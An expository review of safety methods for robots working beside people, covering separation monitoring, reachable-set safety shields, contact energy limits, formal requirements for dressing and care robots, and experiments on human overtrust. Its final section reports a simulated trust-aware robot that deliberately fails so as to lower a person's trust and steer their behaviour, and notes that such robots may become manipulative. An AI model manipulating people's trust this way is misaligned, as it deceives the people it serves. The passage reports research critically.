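Many cells apply the rule with a laser scanner that monitors two areas around the robot. In the cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, the robot runs at full speed while the outer "warning field" is empty, slows steadily as a person comes closer, and stops when the person enters the inner "protective field".

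### A check before every movement

A fixed field stops the robot even if the person is on the opposite side of the robot from the moving arm. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich avoids this by calculating reachable sets, which contain every position a body could occupy within a given time, under stated limits on speed or acceleration. Suppose a tracking system locates a hand to within 2 centimetres, and the hand can move at 1.6 metres per second in any direction. The hand is then within 0.18 metres of its measured position after 0.1 seconds, and within 0.66 metres after 0.4 seconds.

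A limit on acceleration can shrink the set over short times. If a resting hand can accelerate at no more than 10 metres per second squared (an invented figure), it moves at most ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05 metres in the first 0.1 seconds, compared with 0.16 metres under the speed limit alone.

In 2018, Pereira and Althoff published a method for calculating the reachable sets of human arms. In 2022, Schepp, Thumm and colleagues presented SaRA, a tool that encloses each body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap. The robot's reachable set is narrow because its planned path is known.

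Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built these sets into a "safety shield", a program between the robot's planner and its motors. The shield repeats the following steps more than a hundred times a second:

1. Take the next short piece of the planned movement and add an emergency stop along the same path.
2. Calculate every position that the robot and each part of the person's body could occupy until the robot has stopped.
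3. If the two sets never overlap, carry out the short movement. If they do, carry out the emergency stop that passed the previous check.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, and it makes a movement only if a verified stop can follow, so it always has a verified stop available. This remains true however long the robot runs and whichever program chooses the movements. The shield can therefore protect people while the robot's neural network is still learning by trial and error, without anyone having to verify the network.

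### The cost in lost time

The robot also has to slow down for dangerous movements that the person could make but never does. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this delays the robot. Six people each did five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes beside a robot arm that stood still. The researchers then simulated the arm moving among the recorded people under various safety rules. The table shows how much of its path the arm completed, compared with an arm that ignored the people.

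| Safety rule | Path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 metres of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never move faster than 0.25 metres per second | 38.5% |
| Stop if the reachable sets overlap | 59.2% |
| If they overlap, slow down enough to make contact harmless | 92.6% |

The first and third rules both aim to prevent any contact with a moving robot, and the reachable sets save much time. The fixed zone did badly partly because the tasks kept people inside it. The recorded people could not respond to the simulated arm, but trials with a real moving arm gave similar results for the last two rules (55.9% and 93.7%).

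The separation formula can be costly even when the robot measures the distance continuously. Solving it for the robot's speed, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does, gives the fastest permitted approach at a distance d:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a T_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − a T_r − v_h

where a is the robot's braking deceleration and C now covers all the margins. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.25 metres. With a person who always approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the robot may then move at 1.4 metres per second from two metres away and at 0.56 from one metre. At 0.49 metres it must stand still.

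In simulations of 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements, a robot under this rule averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. The researchers' controller averaged 81% and completed 789 laps, though it missed 7% of its target points. Moving about five times as fast is not enough to explain completing about 19 times as many laps, so the figure of 41 may overstate how much the standard rule slows the robot's work.

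Their controller saves time by not allowing for the worst case. It measures the person's acceleration and treats it as constant while the robot brakes. In a test with a real person, the robot sometimes moved towards them when the predicted separation was already below the minimum. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin, which would lose some of the time saved.

### Do people stay within the limits?

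The figure of 1.6 metres per second is a brisk walking pace. It comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective sensors, which also gives 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains. Both speeds are design conventions that a running person exceeds, so "whatever the person does" means whatever they do at up to about walking speed. The 2024 study applied the walking figure to every part of the body, including the hands. At 2.0 metres per second, a hand could move 16 centimetres further in 0.4 seconds than the study allows for.

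Motion recordings could show how often people move faster than this. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) used Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded movements, but they first removed all test data that exceeded the limit of 2.0 metres per second and do not report how much they removed. In the remaining data, the reachable sets missed about five joint positions in a million, presumably because the initial joint positions estimated from the camera images were wrong. This is good evidence for the calculation, but it does not show whether people keep to the limit.

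The evidence on acceleration is also weak. Parma and colleagues acknowledge that people move jerkily and assume that a 25-centimetre margin absorbs the resulting errors. But their robot sometimes came too close, which suggests that the margin is not always enough.

The 2026 Munich and Stanford study mainly aimed to make the sets smaller. Its system predicts the person's movement from camera images and draws a sphere around each predicted joint position, large enough to have contained the true position in 99.99% of the recordings used for calibration. The median volume of the sets was 0.09 cubic metres, compared with 0.69 under the speed limit alone.

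To estimate the danger, the researchers took the 436 test predictions in which at least one joint had left its sphere, and placed them at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times. In four cases the robot hit the person after the check had passed. They calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that dangerous failures occur at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or about once in 120 years of continuous operation. This is just below 10⁻⁶, the upper limit for the safety grade that cobots commonly need.

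However, all the test movements came from a single person, and replaying them billions of times cannot show how anyone else moves. The simulation also has the person in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. At 30 minutes an hour, the calculated limit would be roughly 13 times higher.

Every method in this section also depends on detecting the person. If a camera misses a second worker behind a shelf, the robot calculates no reachable set for that worker and the check passes. The 2026 system assumes that exactly one person is in view, and does not yet handle people entering or leaving the workspace. It also has no backup for its single chain of cameras and software, so Thumm and colleagues say that it cannot meet fault-tolerance requirements on its own.

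### When touching is part of the job

A robot that must stop before any contact cannot pull a sleeve over someone's arm or guide their hand. For such tasks, the standards allow power and force limiting, which permits contact too weak to injure anyone. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots, uses a very cautious version for handovers, in which a shield slows the robot to 5 millimetres per second before any contact.

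SARA shield, the method in the last row of the table above, allows higher speeds. When the reachable sets overlap, it checks whether the robot's kinetic energy at that moment would be below a limit for the part of the body it might hit:

½mv² < E

where m is the robot's effective mass at the point of contact. For blunt surfaces, E is 0.49 joules for a hand, 1.6 for the chest and 0.11 for the face. In one of the experiments the effective mass was 4.26 kilograms. At that mass, the robot may hit a hand at up to 0.48 metres per second but a face at only 0.23. The standard's simpler rule, a top speed of 0.25 metres per second, would be slightly too fast for the face.

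The limits also depend on whether the person can recoil. A sharp edge may strike a free hand with 0.375 joules, but only 0.02 joules if the hand is trapped against a table. The shield therefore uses the reachable sets to check whether trapping is possible, for example whether the robot is moving towards the table and the gap between them could become narrower than the hand. Without this distinction, the shield would treat every contact as trapping, and the arm would complete 82.3% of its path instead of 92.6%. The researchers drove the robot 100 times into a device that measures the force on a trapped body part, and the force never exceeded the limit.

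The energy limits are less certain than the geometry. The limits for blunt contact come from the standard, which is based on when people begin to feel pain. The limits for sharp tools hitting a free hand come from experiments on skin damage, and Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves like an animal's dewclaw. As a result, a wedge-shaped tool is allowed to hit a free hand with 2.0 joules, four times the limit for a blunt surface.

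*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses the blunt limits to check a factory robot. The robot's peak energy of 0.295 joules is acceptable for the hands, arms and torso, which the researchers considered the most exposed. But it is nearly three times the limit for the face, and the hazards in SAFER-HRC's screwdriving cell include a worker leaning in to watch.

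### A stopped robot can still do harm

SARA shield's proof assumes that people do not actively move into a painful contact, so it counts only the robot's speed when calculating the impact energy. The shield allows for a person moving at 1.6 metres per second only when it works out where contact might happen. At that speed, a hand with an effective mass of about 0.6 kilograms carries 0.77 joules, which is above the limit of 0.49 joules even if the robot is standing still. The guarantee therefore does not cover a resident who trips and falls against the arm.

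Stopping can also cause an injury. If a robot is supporting a patient who is learning to walk again, a sudden stop may make the patient fall. And stopping the strawberry robot's wheels does not turn off its ultraviolet lamp.

The time a humanoid robot takes to stop is uncertain because it depends on the robot's balance and where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore bases its separation distance on the longest stop measured and does not call the distance certified. A humanoid may also walk towards the sensor's boundary while a person approaches from the other side, so the formula for the distance has to add their speeds.

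### The person as an opponent

The shield enforces one requirement, that the robot must not hit anyone while moving, or must not hit them too hard. Modelling the interaction as a game between the robot and the person extends worst-case reasoning to other properties expressed in temporal logic. The person may make any move the rules allow, and the robot wins if the property holds however the person plays. Reactive synthesis searches automatically for a winning strategy, which tells the robot what to do in every situation. If it finds one, the resulting controller satisfies the property by construction.

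In an invented example, a robot and a person face each other in a corridor marked out in squares. Each turn, the person may step forward one square, and a moving robot advances one square. If the robot brakes, it advances one more square that turn and then stays still. The robot loses if it is moving when the two meet.

The search starts from positions where the robot has lost and works backwards. A moving robot one or two squares from the person has already lost, because they may meet before it finishes braking. At three or four squares it must brake immediately, since another turn at full speed could bring it within two squares of the person. At five or more it can carry on. The search therefore produces a separation distance, in squares, that nobody had to write into the rules.

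A robot that never leaves its charger would also win this game. Suppose the robot must also take a tray to the kitchen, written F (robot in kitchen). The person can now win by standing in the kitchen doorway forever, so the search correctly finds no winning strategy for the robot. Most useful tasks have this problem, because a person who is free to do anything can usually get in the way.

Tumova and colleagues describe several remedies. The designer can weaken the requirement, give the robot new skills, or add assumptions about its surroundings. A widely used form of synthesis, called GR(1), has assumptions built in. It looks for a strategy that satisfies

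φ_e ⇒ φ_g

meaning that if the assumptions φ_e hold, the robot achieves the goals φ_g. For the tray, φ_e could be G F (doorway clear), which says that the doorway always becomes clear again at some point. The robot can then wait next to the door and go through at the next opportunity. If crossing takes several turns, the assumption has to be stronger, because the person could step aside and return before the robot gets through.

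The assumption is a small model of human behaviour, and somebody has to judge whether it is true of the people in the building. It is false for a resident who has collapsed in the doorway, and the strategy may then leave the robot waiting there with the tray.

The formula also has a loophole, because it is true whenever the assumption is false. If the robot can park so close to the doorway that the person cannot get out, the doorway never becomes clear, so the assumption fails and the robot satisfies the formula without delivering anything. To prevent this, the designer can require the robot to always leave the person a way out.

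## What should a robot be required to do for the person it helps?

The tray robot that traps a person in the kitchen still satisfies its formula, so the requirement itself is wrong. Requirements are easy to get wrong when a robot helps with something as intimate as getting dressed. Robot-assisted dressing is a good case to study because researchers have published every step from the list of hazards to the formulas.

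### From hazards to formulas

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) analysed a two-armed Baxter robot that helps people put on a jacket or a surgical gown. The researchers drew the robot's task as a flowchart and asked at each point whether the robot could leave something out, do something it shouldn't, act too early or too late, or get a value wrong. They found 105 hazards this way, and another 41 by separately analysing the user's actions, such as a sudden movement or a loss of balance. The mildest grade of hazard was "annoyance", which they included because repeated false alarms can make the user lose trust in the robot.

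Other researchers then wrote 146 requirements in ordinary English, the same number as the hazards. *Plenty to FRET About*, from November 2026, translates them into formulas with NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). The engineer writes each requirement in FRETISH, a restricted English with fixed places for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. FRET then generates the temporal logic from it. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on dressing robots.

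The researchers split some of the original requirements and merged others that demanded the same behaviour, which left 117 different requirements. Of these, 44 require an immediate response and 38 require one thing to happen before another. Only ten set a time limit. Another seven use "eventually" or give no timing, which FRET treats as equivalent.

| Original wording | FRETISH version |
|---|---|
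| Stop immediately on losing track of the user | Stop in the same time step |
| Take corrective action "in a timely manner" | Within 30 seconds |
| Detect potential collisions "with a high level of accuracy" | With probability at least 0.9 |
| Complete the task only when the dressing is correct | Correct dressing before completion |

The 30 seconds and the 0.9 come from the expert's laboratory experience. FRET can show that "timely" is vague, but it cannot determine the right number.

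A formula can also differ from the sentence it came from. For the collision requirement, FRET generated

P≥1 [ G (potential collision → P≥0.9 [collision detected]) ]

The inner part refers to the moment of the potential collision. In any one state of the model, the robot either has detected the collision or has not, so the probability is 1 or 0, and "at least 0.9" means "always". The requirement is therefore stricter than intended, and a robot that detects 95% of potential collisions would fail it. The "before" requirements are more lenient than they sound. They restrict only the order of events, so a robot that never finishes dressing anyone satisfies "correct dressing before completion".

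The researchers next checked realisability, meaning whether any robot could satisfy all the requirements together. One requirement was that the robot confirm a command immediately if it was ambiguous or risky. Two others required it to use several means of communication before confirming if the speech was incomplete or background noise drowned it out. The robot cannot do both when it receives an ambiguous command in a noisy room. The proposed revision requires the robot to use several means of communication before it confirms an ambiguous command, but no longer requires it to confirm, so a robot that never confirms an ambiguous command would comply. The paper does not report whether the revised set passed the check.

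Most of the other failures arose because the requirements don't specify the robot's starting state. Some checks ran out of time. The researchers checked each of six categories separately, so they could not detect conflicts between categories, such as between a safety requirement and a communication requirement. The check also ignores probabilities. FRET cannot express that a "correct" value must also be "valid" and "accurate". At the chosen level of detail, it also gave the same formula to the duty to listen for the user's voice while the robot is talking and the duty to fall silent when the user speaks.

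### "Stop", with an arm in the sleeve

Suppose a designer requires that when the person says stop, the robot halts within half a second (an invented requirement). With time in seconds, the formula is

G (person says stop → F[0,0.5] robot halted)

This formula is stricter than the original requirements for the Baxter robot, which allow the robot almost a second to respond to a voice command. But it lets the robot halt for an instant and then carry on, so the designer should add that the robot stays still until the person tells it to continue. If "person says stop" is true in the model only when the robot recognises the word, a robot with a broken microphone also satisfies the formula, much as Care-O-bot's medicine property could hold even if nobody took any medicine.

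Suppose the person says "stop" because the sleeve has caught on their elbow and is pulling the arm backwards. A robot that halts but keeps hold of the sleeve leaves the arm in that position. This behaviour satisfies the formula, so a model checker would report no error. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues warn that an emergency stop can harm someone a robot is dressing.

The designer could add a second requirement:

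G (arm caught → F[0,3] sleeve loose)

If the robot has to move to loosen the sleeve, the two requirements conflict whenever the person says stop while an arm is caught and doesn't tell the robot to continue. A tool can find this conflict, but only after somebody has thought of the second requirement. The designer might then have the robot halt if the arm is free, but stop pulling within half a second and ease the sleeve back if the arm is caught. Opening the gripper is not always safe either, because a person leaning against the garment could fall.

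The FRET requirements allow the same problem. One of them requires the robot to stop all movement as soon as it loses track of the user, and a sleeve may hide the user's arm from the camera when the arm is halfway through it.

Safety standards offer limited guidance here. According to Delgado Bellamy and colleagues, exoskeletons are the only physically assistive robots in the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots. They found no standard with guidance for tasks in which contact is the purpose, and they want standards to treat safe, continuous contact as something the robot has to achieve.

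ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision released for public comment, partly addresses this. It goes through the hazards one by one and, for most of them, covers safe design, safeguards, information for the user and verification, in that order. The topics include mental stress, physical contact during interaction, autonomous decisions and ways of stopping the robot. The new edition covers service robots in homes and businesses but excludes industrial and medical ones. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, but in June 2026 it still listed the draft as awaiting approval and had not yet replaced the 2014 edition.

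### Checking for snags during dressing

A robot can also check whether it is meeting its requirements while it works. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that responds when a garment snags. When the robot detects too much force, it asks the user for help, changes its path to free the garment, or aborts the task. If the user reports pain, it slows down step by step and aborts if necessary. The team tested these responses in physical trials with simulated snags.

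A second layer estimates what is likely to happen next. It uses a Markov chain, a model in which every step has a probability, with ten task stages such as "potential snag" and "task aborted". The robot updates the probabilities by mixing an initial estimate with its observations, and recent observations can count for more. Suppose the initial chance of a snag is 10%, with the weight of ten observations, and the garment then snags in three of five movements (invented figures). If all five count equally, the new estimate is

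(10/15) × 0.10 + (5/15) × 0.60 = 0.27

Running a model checker during dressing would take too long, so the researchers used one beforehand to derive a formula for the chance of each important outcome, with the uncertain probabilities left as symbols. During dressing, the robot only inserts the current values. For example, if the risk that a snag gets worse unnoticed exceeds 50%, the robot yields to the person's movements or aborts.

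One of the requirements is that at least 90% of dressing attempts succeed, which the researchers write as

P≥0.9 [ F dressing complete ]

This formula is much weaker than the sentence, because their model starts again after an abort. If each attempt had only a 30% chance of success, the robot would still complete the task eventually with probability 1. Nearly any robot would pass. A formula closer to the sentence is

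P≥0.9 [ (not aborted) U (dressing complete) ]

where U means "until". Another of their requirements sets a time limit, which also avoids the problem, but the researchers use it only in simulation.

The definition of "dressing complete" is also generous. The model enters this state, and counts the task as a success, when the planned movement ends, even if the robot has noticed a possible snag and done nothing about it. The paper's text says that the risk of an unnoticed escalation rises if the robot is more likely to go on monitoring without acting, but because of this definition, the printed formula gives the opposite result. When the robot has a 90% chance of noticing a potential snag at each step, raising the chance that it merely goes on monitoring from 0 to 10% cuts the calculated risk from 52% to 9%.

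### Good manners as formulas

Robots that talk to people also need social rules. In 2018, Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues, in *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions*, presented RoVer, a tool for designing a robot's conversations from building blocks such as greeting someone, asking a question and handing over an object. A model checker runs in the background and warns the designer about breaches of social norms. Two of the norms are:

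- G (person speaking → robot not speaking): the robot never interrupts.
- F (farewell): the robot eventually says goodbye.

Norms can conflict. A delivery robot should look at the package while handing it over, but glance aside now and then while speaking. If it speaks during the handover, RoVer prompts the designer to choose which norm takes priority.

Nine students used RoVer to design an information robot for the entrance of a university building. Five then received feedback from the model checker, while four looked for errors by hand. The gap between the students' estimates of how many errors they had made and the actual number, adjusted for the complexity of the design, was 0.13 with feedback and 0.31 without. The students with feedback also found errors easier to locate and understand, but they were not significantly faster and their final designs were not significantly better. They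 reported more effort, 3.70 against 2.75. Porfirio and colleagues tested only whether feedback reduced effort. A two-sided test on the published averages suggests that it increased effort (p ≈ 0.02), although nine people are too few to be sure.

RoVer also reports violations that would rarely happen, so the researchers planned to add probabilities. Later tools include VeriPlan (cited in *Distill*, 2026), which combines formal verification with large language models to help ordinary users plan a robot's tasks.

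The right norm also depends on the setting. Porfirio and colleagues cite a study of a hospital delivery robot whose bids for attention seemed friendly in one unit and disruptive in another, where the staff had less time for interruptions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues add that some requirements can't be expressed using only the positions and speeds in a typical robot model. For example, a rehabilitation robot has to keep a patient upright but help as little as possible, because extra help reduces the benefit of the exercise. Failures also vary in seriousness, but an ordinary true-or-false formula only records whether a violation occurred. Standing too close to someone may not matter, whereas dropping an object that the person is helping to carry could damage the person's relationship with the robot for a long time.

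### Falls, smoke alarms and consent

Researchers in York, Toronto and Montreal write rules for a wider range of norms, which they call SLEEC: social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, explain the method with a home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The team starts from a principle, such as autonomy, and chooses something the robot can observe to stand for it, such as whether the person assents. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users then help to write the rules. Two of them are, in paraphrase:

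- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, do not call for four minutes.

Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a moment later. The first rule requires a call that the second forbids. Software that checks the rules for conflicts finds this case. A further check shows that the second rule also stops the robot from calling for an unconscious person, who needs help most but cannot assent. The repaired rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive, and only for one minute.

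The repair removes the conflict, but it also weakens every refusal. The robot may now call against the person's wishes after any fall, even without a fire, once a minute has passed. An exception for smoke alarms would also have removed the conflict, while leaving other refusals in force for the full four minutes. Choosing between these repairs means deciding how much a refusal should count, which the software cannot do.

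Errors can return after the rules have passed the check. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail, a program that enforces the repaired rule while the robot runs. As described, it blocks the call unless the person assents or a more urgent event, such as a smoke alarm, takes priority. A robot built this way would again fail to make the call when the person is unconscious.

Model checking can also check the robot's design against the rules. In one example, the engineers let the robot delay its response to a fall while it was fetching ingredients. In the counterexample, five minutes pass between the fall and the call, one minute more than the rule allows.

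Consent can change during a task, too. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a new consent setting forbids outdoor tracking of a patient while the system is monitoring the patient's vital signs outdoors. The system must then either ignore the new setting or fail to monitor the patient. The rule checker found this conflict and identified the rules that caused it.

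*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest count of such faults. Eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor, an ethicist and two engineers, wrote 233 rules for various systems, and its tool found 40 faults in them. The tool looks for rules that conflict whenever they apply, rules that conflict only in certain situations, redundant rules, sets of rules that forbid something the system needs to do, and sets that permit a known harm. In a later trial, four people resolved faults faster with a version that gave shorter explanations, though its automatic completion of rules also helped. Neither study measured how many faults a careful reader would have found without the tool.

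### Can a formula contain dignity?

Many people would object that comfort, dignity and consent cannot be reduced to formulas. Under one rule in Kolyakov and colleagues' paper, the robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. This protects one aspect of dignity but may violate another, because it overrides the wishes of an undressed person who wants the curtains open. The fall rule treats assent as either yes or no, but a frightened or confused person may say yes without understanding the question. Calinescu and colleagues accept that people interpret values such as dignity differently, and cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable situation.

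A partial rule can still be useful. The conflict between the fall and the smoke alarm exists whatever autonomy means, and it is better to discover it before the robot enters anyone's home. The objection is stronger against claims that the rules are complete. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a process in which experts and stakeholders revise the rules until they have dealt with every concern they identified, but they can miss concerns. The check for permitted harms has the same limit, because somebody has to describe a harm before the tool can look for it. A set of rules without conflicts may therefore not cover a robot that undresses someone in front of visitors.

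Some rules also require abilities the robot may not have. The repaired fall rule works only if the robot can tell whether the person on the floor is responsive, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and watching for a reaction. Calinescu and colleagues say the project should be cancelled if the developers cannot provide a necessary ability or the people involved cannot agree on the rules, and they count cancellation as a good outcome.

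## What do the models miss when people react to the robot?

In nearly all of these models, the person's habits stay the same over time. Real people learn what a robot usually does and come to rely on it, test it or stop using it, so their behaviour depends on how the robot has acted in the past.

Some verification methods can handle people whose responses to the robot change over time. A model checker that examines every possible sequence of a person's choices already covers a resident who ignores reminders at first and later heeds every one. Growing trust can invalidate its result only if it leads the resident to do something the model doesn't include. Results based on fixed probabilities are easier to invalidate. If a patient obeys 70% of instructions in the first week and 95% after a month, any success rate calculated from the 70% is out of date by then.

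### Orange juice in a plant pot

The Robot House team studied trust in the same project as the Liverpool proofs. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment.

Forty people came to a house one at a time, supposedly to have lunch with a friend, and found only the friend's robot at home. For some of them the robot worked well. For the others it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. The robot then made four odd requests: to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop, and log in with a password the robot gave them.

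People who had seen the faults rated the robot as less trustworthy, but they were not significantly less likely to do what it asked. In all, 27 of the 40 poured the juice. According to *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), the conference paper on the same experiment, people's willingness to comply with a request depended on whether they could undo its effects.

The experiment shows that many people comply with a robot they have just seen go wrong. It does not show that faults have no influence on compliance, because if the two groups were equal in size, it could have missed a true difference of nearly 30 percentage points for the orange juice. A small student study by Kannan, Yu and colleagues (2018), *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, found no significant difference even in trust ratings, but it had too few participants to be conclusive.

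When Salem and colleagues asked people to explain their actions, 26 described following instructions automatically, without questioning them. Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned being in an experiment, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. People might comply less in their own homes, but an ethics board would be unlikely to approve a test with real risks.

The Care-O-bot proofs could not have revealed this problem, because ruining a friend's plant is not among the resident's 133 options.

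### Following a faulty robot out of a fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues tested people under more pressure in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led volunteers to a conference room. Sometimes it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While each volunteer sat reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the volunteer had used to enter.

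All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it make mistakes. Because that half was only 13 people, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would follow the robot after seeing such mistakes reaches down to 75%. Following it was also not obviously foolish, since the back exit was real and the smoke was in the hallway they had come through. Smaller follow-up tests are better evidence of misplaced trust, because some people followed the robot's directions even when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture.

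The same researchers had found the opposite in virtual buildings, where people did not follow a faulty robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in real danger may make people rely on a robot more. If so, a probability measured in a calm rehearsal could be wrong in the emergency the robot was built for.

*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a later physical test with a less one-sided result. Smoke alarms sounded while a robot beckoned people towards a distant, unfamiliar exit, and 12 of the 14 followed it. The researchers then trained a model on the recordings to predict an evacuee's position a quarter of a second ahead, but left out the two people who had not followed. Checking an evacuation robot against this model would therefore not show how it performs with people who don't follow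 it.

Crowds weaken the robot's influence. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that most people in simulated evacuations followed the crowd instead of the robot. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites another group's experiment with a physical robot, which influenced only about 12% of the evacuees. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that a robot can regain influence by explaining itself, even when the explanation is uninformative.

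### When people refuse

Outside emergencies, people often refuse robots' requests. Serena Booth had a robot ask students to let it into a locked dormitory. Robohub's *In automation we trust* reports that individuals let it in 19% of the time and groups 71% of the time. When the robot carried a box of cookies, individuals became as willing as groups, and many of those who let it in recognised that it was a security risk.

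*Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) describes both results and reports a new one. The researchers asked students in a university library to follow a delivery robot, which stopped in front of an emergency exit. Nobody opened the door. This seems to contradict the result of the staged fire, but the robot could only beep, and people were unsure what they were supposed to do. When it nudged the door, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning. An obvious fault may therefore affect compliance more if it happens at the moment of the request than if it happens a few minutes earlier.

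The Georgia Tech researchers suspected that their robot had become an authority figure. But authority may not make a robot more persuasive, at least outside emergencies. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a University of Toronto experiment with 32 people in which a robot was less persuasive when the researchers presented it as the one in charge than as a person's assistant.

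People can also keep distrusting a robot after its faults are fixed. Washburn and colleagues describe three remote-controlled combat robots that went to Iraq in 2007. The robots had moved unexpectedly in earlier tests, and although engineers improved the design before certifying it, soldiers still refused to take them on patrol. A proof that a robot is now safe may likewise fail to reassure people who remember its faults.

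### How often do people make mistakes beside a robot?

These experiments measure whether people comply with the robot, which is a mistake only when the robot is wrong. Rates for ordinary mistakes, such as skipping a step or reaching in too early, are much harder to find. Askarpour's 2020 review gives none and calls for companies and users to pool their logs into shared data sets for assembly, service robots and other kinds of work.

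The BERT 2 trials provide one usable figure. Webster and colleagues linked seven failures in 98 handovers to gentle pulling, a rate of 7%. The 95% interval is roughly 3% to 14%, or wider if some volunteers were more prone to pulling gently than others. The rate also depends on the robot, because a more sensitive hand would have accepted the same pull.

### More trust, more wrong doses

Suppose that the reminder robot reminds the resident once a day. With probability 0.01 the reminder is wrong and names a tablet that the resident should not take. The resident heeds right and wrong reminders equally often (all of this is invented). The chance of at least one wrong dose in 30 days is

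1 − (1 − 0.01h)³⁰

where h is the share of reminders the resident heeds. At 70% it is about 19%, and at 95% about 25%. Over the same month, the average number of ignored reminders falls from 9 to 1.5. Greater trust therefore makes "the resident takes the tablet" more likely and "the resident never takes a wrong tablet" less likely. A designer who checked only the tablet-taking property would want the robot to be as persuasive as possible.

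A resident who heeded 95% of correct reminders but caught half of the wrong ones would do better, with a 13% chance of a wrong dose. Researchers call this calibrated trust, or trust that matches what the system can do. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes it as a central concern of the field, because people neglect a capable system when they trust it too little and rely on one that may fail when they trust it too much.

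The resident may not learn from experience to be careful. With one error in a hundred days on average, there is a 74% chance that the first month passes without any, so most residents would see at least a month of correct reminders before the first wrong one. A month-long trial could also mislead the designer, because an estimate based on how often residents heed reminders at the start would understate the later risk of a wrong dose.

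### Trust as a hidden state

A formal model can include this effect by giving the person a trust level that rises when the robot succeeds and falls when it fails. The robot cannot observe trust directly, so researchers often use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden. The robot assigns a probability to each trust level, updates these probabilities after each thing the person does, and uses them to choose its next action.

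Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a model from the answers of 222 people online. The participants watched a robot clear bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. For each object they chose whether to step in, and then rated their trust from 1 to 7. If the current trust is θ, the model draws the next value from a normal distribution with the average

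αθ + β

where α and β depend on what has just happened, for example whether the robot dropped a bottle. People with more trust step in less, especially to save the glass.

The researchers then tested a robot that never failed and that moved the bottles first and the glass last. People stepped in to save the glass less often than they did when a robot started with the glass, by 31% in an online test with 201 people and by 71% in a laboratory test with 20. The evidence for the trust variable is weaker. The model with trust fitted the data only slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4). It also has at least three more parameters, and the Akaike criterion, a standard penalty for extra parameters, roughly cancels the advantage.

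Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten. The best plan starts with the can, to see whether the person steps in. If the person doesn't, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person will trust it less and rescue the glass. This plan scored better on average than one that maximised trust (−1.36 against −1.65), but it works by misleading the person. *ToP-ToM* (2023) discusses how a robot may also become manipulative, and damage the relationship in the long run, if it plans around people who ignore its advice or do the opposite when their trust is low.

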